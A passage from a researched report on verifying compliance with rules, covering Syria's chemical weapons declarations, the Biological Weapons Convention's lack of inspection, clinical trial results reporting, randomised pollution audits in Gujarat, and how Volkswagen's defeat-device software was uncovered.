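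The inspectors soon doubted that the list was complete. They took samples, interviewed scientists and compared the answers with Syrian documents. Syria often responded to evidence of omissions by amending its declaration, which it did more than a dozen times. In 2014, for instance, it disclosed a plant that had made the poison ricin. It also said that it had converted about 2,000 chemical bombs into conventional ones and used most of them, a claim the inspectors could not confirm.

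Honest states also amend their declarations, because old records contain mistakes. But Syria's amendments kept revealing more of a weapons programme that the government claimed to have disclosed in full. Inspectors have raised 26 issues with Syria's declaration since 2014, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). In May 2026, 19 were still open, involving potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions.

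Syria also went on using chemical weapons, including sarin in Khan Shaykhun in 2017. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave it 90 days to declare the facilities used for three attacks in March 2017 and resolve the questions about its declaration. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the treaty's members suspended its voting rights, the first time they had punished a member this way, as Newsday notes. Losing a vote in The Hague mattered little to a government fighting for survival. Russia protected Syria from stronger action in the UN Security Council, and in 2017 it vetoed the renewal of a joint UN–OPCW investigation that had identified who carried out chemical attacks.

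### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor promised to help the inspectors. The OPCW had information pointing to more than 100 suspicious locations, in addition to the 26 that Syria had declared. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 of them and concluded that at least four might have to be declared. If the rest were similar, about 20 in all might have to be declared, but inspectors did not choose which locations to visit at random.

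Samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents. In May 2026 inspectors in Syria found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026).

In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, its first such verification in Syria since 2014. The bombs belonged to the treaty's category for unfilled munitions and related equipment (Reuters, *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons*, 2026). By then Syria had also reported another production plant and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In early November inspectors identified more equipment that they believe was used to make or deliver chemical weapons (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*,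 2026).

The OPCW says Assad's government tried "continually, but unsuccessfully" to mislead it about the size of the programme. Inspectors recognised early on that the declaration was incomplete, and they never certified it. But it took more than 12 years, and a change of government, to find these bombs.

Even with the new government's help, inspectors may never get a complete list. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. After Assad fell, Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites to keep the weapons away from radical groups, and the strikes may also have destroyed evidence. OPCW staff had to leave Syria in March 2026 because of the regional war. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, has said he does not expect a "100-percent accurate declaration".

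Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports that the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances". Members had insisted that Syria meet all the conditions from 2020 before it could vote again, but in November 2025 they let the Council take partial progress into account. The new government regained its vote because it had opened sites and archives, although no one could yet confirm that its declaration was complete.

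### Why the biological treaty has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 members (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). It allows them to keep dangerous organisms for peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines, in quantities those purposes justify. No international body checks the quantities or the purposes.

Until the late 1960s, diplomats discussed chemical and biological weapons together. Britain then proposed a separate biological treaty, which it expected to be easier to agree on. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them, and was willing to accept a ban it could not verify. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. An early British draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints, but the final treaty sends them to the Security Council, where any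 permanent member can veto an investigation.

Russia took a complaint to the UN Security Council in 2022, accusing the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukraine. The United States denied the accusation. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, while three members opposed it and ten abstained.

Since 1987 members have also exchanged annual declarations called confidence-building measures. The forms cover high-security laboratories, biodefence research, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks of disease and past weapons programmes. In recent years between half and three-fifths of members have submitted them. States face no penalty for failing to submit, and nobody verifies the forms. Many governments also keep theirs from the public.

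### How the verification protocol failed

From 1995 to 2001, members negotiated a protocol that would have created an inspectorate and required states to declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain large vaccine plants. Inspectors would have visited a random selection of declared sites and investigated suspected violations at short notice.

The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001 and said no amendment could fix it. Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, argued that the protocol would not catch determined cheats, who could work at undeclared sites, and that inspections would expose American biodefence research and drug companies' trade secrets. The American government also feared that other countries would use the protocol to attack export controls on biological equipment.

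European governments and other supporters thought regular visits would make a secret programme riskier and more expensive, though they did not claim that inspectors would catch every violation. They also thought governments needed a lawful way to investigate a suspicion. Some independent experts found the draft too weak, but they partly blamed the United States, which had pressed for fewer and less intrusive visits.

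In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed several secret American biodefence projects. In one, officials had built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment to learn whether such a plant would be easy to detect. This supported the American argument that small facilities are hard to find, but it also showed that the United States had its own reasons to avoid inspectors' questions. In December the American delegation proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the treaty's review conference broke up without an agreement.

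### Whether inspectors could verify biology

Biology has no equivalent of the nuclear inspectors' significant quantity, because organisms multiply. Bacteria that divide every 30 minutes increase about a million-fold in ten hours, so a state could keep a few frozen tubes instead of a stockpile and grow more bacteria when it wanted them. Vaccine makers use fermenters similar to those a weapons programme would use, and workers can sterilise the equipment before inspectors arrive. Defensive researchers study many of the same organisms as weapons makers, so inspectors may have to judge a laboratory's intentions as well as its contents.

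The Soviet Union's programme is the main historical evidence, and both sides in the debate cite it. The Soviet government helped to write the treaty and then broke it. From the 1970s an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, while the military ran other laboratories. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. From 1987 they submitted confidence-building declarations that omitted the weapons programme. Western governments learned how large it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

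No inspectors had a right of entry during the years this large programme stayed hidden, which weakens the sceptics' argument that its long concealment means inspectors would have little chance of finding a small one. Pasechnik had told British and American experts what to look for before they toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They saw chambers for explosive tests and equipment on a scale that the official explanations did not justify. Their hosts denied making weapons, and Russia later kept foreign visitors out of its military laboratories. The tour shows that trained visitors can recognise signs of a large programme, but not that they could have found it without Pasechnik's help or proved what it was for.

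UN inspectors in Iraq made more progress by following imports. Iraq had bought about 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which bacteria multiply, while its hospitals needed perhaps 200 kg a year. Faced with such discrepancies, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological weapons. Much more came out after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected a month later. But the inspectors' powers after the Gulf War were exceptional, and no state has offered to accept them in peacetime.

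Inspectors with access to sites and trade records would therefore have a reasonable chance of detecting a large military programme with production plants and test ranges, but much less chance of finding a few people in an ordinary laboratory. The 2001 draft was aimed at states, so this weakness alone was not a reason to reject it. Small laboratories have since become more capable, which makes the weakness more serious.

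### Negotiations in late 2026

In December 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with verification on the agenda for the first time in two decades. The group decides by consensus, and in December 2024 it failed to agree even on the less contentious plans for a scientific advisory body and a scheme to help members cooperate on peaceful uses of biology.

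The United States reopened the question of verification in September 2025, when President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by developing "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Such a system might find suspicious patterns in trade records, scientific papers or satellite images faster than human analysts could. But members don't have to supply the data, and if the system flagged a laboratory, no inspector would have the right to enter. Other governments would also want to know who controls the software and whether they can check its conclusions.

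More than a year later, the treaty still had no such system. On 7 December 2026, as the working group met again in Geneva, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the treaty had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Agreement may become harder as the agenda grows. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must also cover threats to agriculture and equipment, and risks from AI.

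### Laboratory registers and DNA orders

Some governments control dangerous organisms through their own laws. In the United States, laboratories that keep listed pathogens and toxins must register, submit to federal inspections and have the government vet staff with access. Britain also requires laboratories to tell the authorities if they hold listed organisms. These rules help keep pathogens away from criminals and careless researchers, but they cannot reassure other countries that a government has no secret weapons programme, because that government controls both the register and the inspectors.

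A register can also miss things that everyone has forgotten. In July 2014, staff clearing a storage room on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health, near Washington, found six vials of smallpox virus that apparently dated from the 1950s. International agreement allowed only two laboratories, in Atlanta and Siberia, to hold the virus. Tests showed that the virus in at least two of the vials could still grow.

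Registration matters less if someone can order a pathogen's genetic material from a company that makes DNA. Many suppliers therefore compare orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Suppliers began doing this voluntarily, and the members of the main industry group claim to hold about 80% of the market.

In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested suppliers' screening by ordering genetic material from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped it. The sales were legal and the material was harmless as delivered, but the result shows that a supplier's promise to screen orders is weak evidence that it will stop a dangerous one.

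In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to replace those rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025.

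## Clinical trials: a compulsory register that was rarely enforced

A clinical trial tests a treatment on human volunteers. US law requires the companies, universities and hospitals responsible for many such trials to enter them in a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, and to post the results there within a year. Anyone can look up an entry and see whether its results are overdue. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the law and can fine a sponsor that ignores a formal notice more than $10,000 a day, but by November 2026 it had never done so.

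### Missing trials and changed outcomes

A company that runs several trials of a drug can publish only the favourable ones. Sim and Detmer (2005), in *Beyond Trial Registration*, give the example of GlaxoSmithKline, which in 2004 settled a $2.5 million lawsuit over suppressed results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. Merck and Pfizer also faced criticism for withholding evidence that a group of painkillers, including Merck's Vioxx, raised the risk of heart disease.

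In 2008 a team led by Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs for the FDA, measured how far selective publication had distorted the evidence on antidepressants. Companies send the FDA their trials when they apply to sell a drug, so the agency's files were more complete than the journals. The FDA had judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in a form that made the result look positive, and three appeared as negative. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive, compared with 51% by the FDA's count.

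Researchers can also mislead readers by changing what they measure. In Study 329, a trial of paroxetine in teenagers, the drug showed no significant benefit on any of the eight outcomes in the original plan. The researchers tested at least 19 more and found a benefit on four. In a 2001 paper, they described the drug as effective.

Testing many outcomes makes a lucky result likely. By convention, researchers call a result significant if a useless drug would produce it less than 5% of the time. If they test k independent outcomes of a useless drug, the chance of at least one significant result is

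1 − 0.95^k.

The chance of at least one false positive is 5% for one outcome, 34% for eight and 75% for 27. Outcomes in real trials overlap, which lowers these figures, but readers can't allow for the problem unless they know how many outcomes the researchers tried.

### Comparing the plan with the paper

Researchers who register a trial before it starts commit to a plan while nobody knows the results. An entry in ClinicalTrials.gov lists the treatment, the planned number of participants, the expected finishing date and the primary outcome, which is the main measure by which the researchers will judge the treatment. Sponsors can edit an entry later, but the earlier versions stay online with their dates.

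Suppose a company registers a trial of a heart drug with deaths at two years as the primary outcome, then publishes a paper reporting only lower blood pressure at six months. A reader can compare the two and ask why the paper leaves out the deaths. If no paper appears, the register entry still shows that the company planned the trial.

Ben Goldacre, a doctor and researcher at the University of Oxford, and his colleagues made this comparison for 67 trials in five leading medical journals, using register entries or earlier protocols. They found enough unexplained differences to send the journals correction letters about 58 of the trials. The journals published 23 of the letters.

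### The journals' condition and the 2007 law

Since 1997 US law had required sponsors to register some trials for serious diseases, but many did not comply. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members edit leading journals, announced that they would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The condition applied to trials that began after 1 July 2005, and older trials had until that September to register. Between May and October 2005 the number of trials in ClinicalTrials.gov rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714.

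The editors could enforce their condition without inspectors or courts, because they could look up a trial in minutes and researchers who wanted to publish had good reason to fear rejection. But the threat had little effect on sponsors that preferred not to publish their results, and not every journal applied the condition. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 698 of them in advance but published journal articles about 750, so at least 52 of the published trials did not meet the editors' condition.

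In 2007 Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act, which required sponsors to report results as well as register trials. It covers trials of FDA-regulated drugs, biological products such as vaccines, and medical devices, but not the first small safety tests of a drug, early feasibility studies of devices, or studies that only observe patients. A sponsor must register within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, a slightly laxer deadline than the journals set. Summary results are due within a year of the "primary completion date", when researchers take the last measurement for the primary outcome. Sponsors can get a delay in some cases, for example if the FDA has not yet approved the product.

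Companies and universities disagreed for years about which trials the law covered. The government clarified this in a rule that took effect in January 2017, which also extended the results-reporting requirement to trials of unapproved products. The first results under the rule were due in January 2018. The maximum fine was $10,000 a day, which inflation adjustments had raised to $12,103 by 2019. At the original maximum, a sponsor that still had not complied a year after its 30-day grace period would owe about $3.65 million.

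Journal editors did more than Congress to get trials registered, but the law did more to get results posted, since the journals' condition did not require researchers to post any and ClinicalTrials.gov had nowhere to put them until 2008. However, the law covers only a small part of the register. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* identifies 1,468 finished trials that still had no results on the register in October 2020. As the study applied US law, only four of them had to post results, although a court ruling in February 2020 had extended the requirement to some older trials.

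### How many sponsors complied

*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (*The Lancet*, 2020), was the first full assessment of the 2017 rule. The researchers downloaded the whole register repeatedly between March 2018 and September 2019 and wrote software to identify the trials the rule covered. On 16 September 2019 the register held 316,342 trials. The rule covered 21,525 of them, and 4,209 of those were due to report results and had no permission to delay.

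Sponsors had reported results for 2,686 of the 4,209 trials (63.8%), including 1,722 (40.9%) on time. The on-time share had stopped improving in July 2018. After adjusting for other differences, DeVito and colleagues found that companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors. Sponsors with many registered trials did far better than those with few. The US government's own trials had the worst record, with 31.4% reported on time.

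These figures probably don't exaggerate the problem, because the researchers left out any trial whose status was unclear. They also counted a trial as reported once the sponsor had submitted results, even if the register's staff were still reviewing them.

More sponsors have reported since then. The FDA (2026) announced in April that 29.6% of the trials "highly likely" to fall under the law had no results in the register. The law firm King & Spalding (2026) noted that the agency did not disclose the period it had examined. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* (2026) gives a lower figure of 21.5%, from an independent tracker. These figures imply that sponsors have now reported 70% to 79% of due trials, compared with 64% in 2019. The newer figures include results that arrived years late, so they don't show that sponsors have become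 more punctual.

### Hundreds of warnings and no fines

The FDA normally begins by sending the sponsor a preliminary notice and inviting it to correct the problem. If the sponsor doesn't respond adequately, the agency can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, and after another 30 days it can seek a fine.

The FDA issued 232 preliminary notices between 2013 and April 2026, about 18 a year, and eight formal ones from 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. The formal notices on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list went to two doctors, an Italian foundation and five companies, none of them among the largest drugmakers, and the list shows no penalties. In October the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, according to Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026).

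DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in over $4 billion in fines by September 2019. In the deterrence inequality, the fine F was large, but the chance p of having to pay it was close to zero. New York City's law on hiring algorithms later had similarly weak enforcement.

### What outsiders could see

The public register did let outsiders do much of the monitoring. The completion date a sponsor enters determines when its results are due, so anyone can check whether they are late. The Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website run from the University of Oxford, does this automatically. It publishes a ranking of sponsors, which the FDA does not, and lists how many days late each overdue trial is.

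The law makes sponsors responsible for keeping their own entries accurate, so they can't easily blame the register for errors. Europe's older register was less useful for holding sponsors responsible. Goldacre, DeVito, Heneghan and colleagues (2018), in *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, found so many contradictory entries that even regulators might have been unable to tell who had complied.

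In 2023 the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 preliminary notices a year, impose fines and publish the notices. The agency refused to commit to a number or to fines, but in December it published every preliminary notice it had sent.

The register reveals an omission only if the sponsor registered the trial. Finding an unregistered trial requires another record, such as a hospital ethics committee's approval or an application to sell the drug.

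### What the register could not confirm

A sponsor can also meet the reporting deadline with false results. Submitting false information breaks the law, but a reader of the register sees only summary figures, such as the average change in each group of patients. To check those figures, an inspector would have to compare them with the records of individual patients. FDA staff can examine much more detailed data when a company applies to sell a drug, and they inspect some of the sites where trials took place. The FDA (2024) warns that a trial's public entry alone is generally not enough to judge whether a product is safe or effective.

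An Egyptian trial of the drug ivermectin against COVID-19 was registered on ClinicalTrials.gov and reported a dramatic fall in deaths. In 2021 a medical student in London obtained the file of patient data, and he and other researchers found dozens of records that seemed to be copies of one another. Nobody could have found these copies from the register entry. The website that had posted the paper withdrew it.

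Some European regulators did not check that a results document contained results. Under an EU law in force since 2022, sponsors upload their results to a new register, the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS). Bruckner (2026), a researcher and founder of TranspariMED, wrote to the French regulator about 25 trials under its supervision that should have reported by November 2025. The sponsors of 17 of them, including Sanofi, Bristol-Myers Squibb and several public hospitals, had broken the rules, and the letter listed each case. In nine of the 17, the sponsor had uploaded a scientific document, so a regulator that only counted files would have missed the violation, but the document lacked the number of participants, some or all of the primary outcomes, or both.

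### Regulators' reasons and the European record

In its reply to the petition, the FDA gave several reasons for not imposing fines. It prefers voluntary compliance, and legal action takes time and staff it could use for other public health work. No software can reliably identify which trials the law covers, so employees have to read confidential files one trial at a time. The agency would then have to prove the violation, possibly through a hearing and two appeals. The FDA also said that more than 430 inspections since 2017 had found few violations. Inspectors could find few violations even with thousands of results missing if they mostly visit established companies, which report more reliably.

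Sponsors fail to report results for various reasons. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing bad results to protect their share price. TranspariMED considers deliberate concealment less common at universities, where reporting a failed treatment does little for a researcher's career. Small sponsors may lack staff who know the rules, and some companies have gone out of business before reporting.

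Europe's older rules covered nearly all drug trials, so regulators there had less trouble deciding who had to report. Even so, Goldacre and colleagues found in 2018 that sponsors had failed to report results for half of the trials where they were due. The complexity of the US law therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Later that year the European Medicines Agency (EMA) planned to chase sponsors whose results were late, as Pink Sheet's *EMA Targets Sponsors That Post Trial Results Too Late* (2018) reported. Some national regulators also began sending reminders. In Britain, a parliamentary committee wrote to universities and threatened to question those that did not improve. By May 2021 the most active British universities and other non-commercial sponsors had reported results for 94% of their due trials. The figure was 69% in Belgium, 58% in Germany and lower still in France and Spain.

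TranspariMED called the reminders from some national regulators "remarkably successful", according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. TranspariMED isn't neutral, because it had campaigned for such reminders, but the EMA also credits its own earlier measures with getting more results posted. The comparison between countries suggests that reporting can rise a long way without fines if someone contacts late sponsors and follows up, but it isn't a controlled experiment. In Britain, for instance, politicians also questioned universities publicly.

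The new European register shows what can happen without that follow-up. Bruckner, in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, reports that of the first 234 trials whose results were due, sponsors posted results on time for 116, late for 20, and posted nothing of substance for 98. National regulators can legally punish these sponsors. Formindep (2026), a French health group, urged the EMA in a published letter to send reminders, check uploaded documents and track compliance publicly, all at low cost. In July the EMA replied in its *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) that the system already reminded sponsors and had recently begun to email them directly. It also said that national regulators were considering further measures, but did not mention fines.

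The European record weakens the FDA's argument about limited resources, at least as a reason for not contacting sponsors. On 30 March 2026 the agency sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, which it could have done years earlier. It told *Undark* magazine, which TranspariMED quotes, that automated email let it reach many sponsors "with existing resources".

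Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania thinks the FDA should go further and "just drop the hammer" by imposing fines. DeVito and colleagues argued that compliance would improve only when regulators routinely imposed them. The British results suggest that this was too pessimistic, but reminders may not persuade a company that has decided to hide a damaging result. The FDA's case for voluntary compliance is weakest for such a company, and a few fines would take far less work than pursuing every late trial.

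## Pollution tests: auditors paid by factories and cars that recognised the test

Regulators can be misled even when they receive every test result they ask for. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired auditors who invented pollution readings. The auditors had a reason to lie because the factories paid them. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars that met the legal emissions limits in a laboratory but exceeded them on the road. The laboratories measured the cars' emissions accurately, but the cars' software could recognise the test conditions.

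### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

Gujarat has required audits of its more polluting factories since 1996, when the state's High Court ordered them because ordinary inspections were failing. An auditor visits a factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. Under the original system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

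To keep auditors honest, the court's rules required them to renew their certification every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the board to strike off anyone who filed a false report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors still had a financial incentive to misreport, because a reputation for leniency brought them more customers and factories would not pay enough to cover honest work. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

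Factories, auditors and the board all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, and the board's staff hardly used them.

### Four changes to the audits

The researchers and the board tested a new system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They picked 233 plants at random to use it in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

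1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

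To set the bonuses, the researchers scored each auditor's readings for nine pollutants:

score = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings.

If an auditor reported 140 units where the college found 240, and the standard deviation was 100, the score for that pollutant was −1. The researchers then averaged the scores. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

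### Readings just under the limit

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise measurements at some plants under the old system. The law allowed boilers to emit at most 150 milligrams of fine particles per cubic metre of gas. The auditors' readings looked very different from those of the colleges:

| Particle readings at plants under the old system | Auditors | Colleges |
|---|---|---|
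| Within the limit | 93% | 41% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |

A cluster of readings just under a limit doesn't by itself prove fraud, because factories might clean up just enough to pass, or officials might have set the limit near what most factories already emitted. In either case the colleges' readings would have clustered there too, but they didn't.

Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system reduced such false readings by about 80%, but auditors still reported suspiciously many particle readings just below the limit.

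Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. They reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement cannot have come only from more honest firms joining the new system.

Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network the economists belong to, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11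 standard deviations, although they had evidence that the high readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. These plants probably responded most to accurate reports because they faced the greatest risk of punishment. When the board's inspectors found a plant less than 50% over a limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit.

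### Which change mattered

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, and 473 plants were too few to test each change separately. Some would probably not work alone. If factories still chose their auditors, a fixed fee would not stop them from looking for a lenient one. An assigned auditor whose readings nobody rechecked could collect the higher fee and go on inventing readings, or take a bribe.

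Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. It did not jump at the other plants. But the researchers did not assign the bonus to auditors at random, so something else that changed at the same time could have contributed.

There is strong evidence that the whole package worked for two years in this market. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might weaken over a longer time if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors. In every other audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. AI companies now also face the question of how to pay auditors.

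### Whether the reform lasted

3ie (2019), which funded the study, reports that the board's leaders approved a permanent version in 2012 and put it into effect in January 2015. It included random assignment, a fee set in advance and repeat checks by academic auditors. Factories now pay the fee themselves but cannot use it to reward a favourable report. J-PAL adds that software assigns the auditors across the state, so officials cannot influence the choice either. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) shows that the board was still assigning auditors at random that year.

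India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), who audits public bodies, examined 26 of the auditors' reports from 2017 to 2019 in *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution. Only six estimated the total amount of air pollution a plant released, and five of those estimates were wrong. The board had not asked the auditors for the missing figures. Gujarat's government replied that the legal limits apply to concentrations, not totals, but said it had now told auditors to calculate both.

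Some air readings in the audit reports also differed from those taken by the board's inspectors and by instruments that measure chimney gases continuously. These differences should have prompted questions, although they don't prove that any reading was false, because pollution varies from day to day. The public could not question the readings because the board did not publish the reports, and the board's own staff had little time to do so. Between 2008 and 2020, the number of permits the board had granted under three main pollution laws more than tripled, while the number of samples it analysed each year rose by only a quarter.

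In August 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules that require random assignment for environmental audits throughout India, not just in Gujarat. But the rules leave the fees to later guidelines, and one clause lists audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company under audit, among an auditor's tasks. If companies can use that clause to choose their own auditors, the old conflict of interest could return. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises the rules for gaps in transparency and in who has authority over what.

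An independent auditor can still measure a plant on an unusual day. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors under both systems arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could have run its pollution controls for the visit and switched them off afterwards. Volkswagen did something similar with software that recognised when a car was being tested.

### How Volkswagen's cars passed

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help to form smog. To measure them, a laboratory puts the car on rollers and a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The schedule makes results comparable between cars but also makes the test easy to recognise. Volkswagen's software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. If these matched a test, it turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving it made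 them less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. US law bans such software as a "defeat device".

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, knew that diesel cars in Europe polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. The United States had stricter limits, and the ICCT wanted to test American models to show European legislators that clean diesel cars were feasible, as Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers, explains. It gave the work to a team at West Virginia University, who exposed the cars although they were not looking for fraud. The award was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

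In spring 2013 the team drove three diesel cars on set routes in California, and drove one of them nearly 4,000 km to Washington State and back. Portable instruments in the car, connected to the exhaust pipe, measured the concentration of each gas and the flow of exhaust from second to second. Multiplying the two gives the mass of gas released each second, and dividing the total by the distance gives grams per kilometre, the same measure that laboratory tests produce.

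The US limit for nitrogen oxides was about 0.04 grams per kilometre. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times that amount on the road and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed near or below the limit, so hills and traffic could not explain the Volkswagens' results.

The two Volkswagens also passed the standard test at a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator. CARB did not depend on Volkswagen for income and its instruments worked properly, but its laboratory could not detect the excess emissions because the cars' software recognised the test and lowered emissions during it. Routine checks by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and by the manufacturers had not revealed the problem either.

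### From a strange result to a confession

Besch, Thiruvengadam, Kappanna and colleagues (2014) published the measurements in May 2014. The results showed a problem but not its cause, because an instrument in the exhaust pipe cannot detect what the engine's software is doing. CARB and the EPA asked Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it announced a voluntary recall of about 500,000 cars to update their software.

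CARB then tested repaired cars in the laboratory and on the road, and found that the update had made little difference on the road. The two regulators told Volkswagen that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the gap between the laboratory and road results. On 3 September 2015 the company's engineers admitted to using a defeat device. The regulators got Volkswagen to talk by withholding approval it needed, much as medical journals could get trials registered by refusing to publish unregistered ones.

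On 18 September the EPA formally accused Volkswagen of breaking the law (CARB, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*). The first notice covered about 482,000 cars, and later ones brought the American total to about 590,000. Volkswagen said 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

In 2016 the company agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States, mainly to buy back or repair cars, compensate owners and pay for measures against pollution. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. American courts sent two employees to prison, and German prosecutors fined the company €1 billion in 2018.

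The American settlements and penalties came to about $19 billion, or more than $30,000 for each car involved, which was more than any plausible saving on emission controls. In the simple model of deterrence, the penalty F was enormous, but cheating could still look worthwhile to people who thought p, the chance of being caught, was close to zero, as it was for about six years. Regulators tested the cars throughout that period, but more laboratory tests of the same kind would not have raised p.

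### Europe's test on ordinary roads

Europe had evidence of a similar gap before the scandal. ICCT (2014) combined measurements from 15 diesel cars on 97 trips and found that their average nitrogen oxide emissions were about seven times the European limit. Most of the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to a group already helping the European Commission design a road test.

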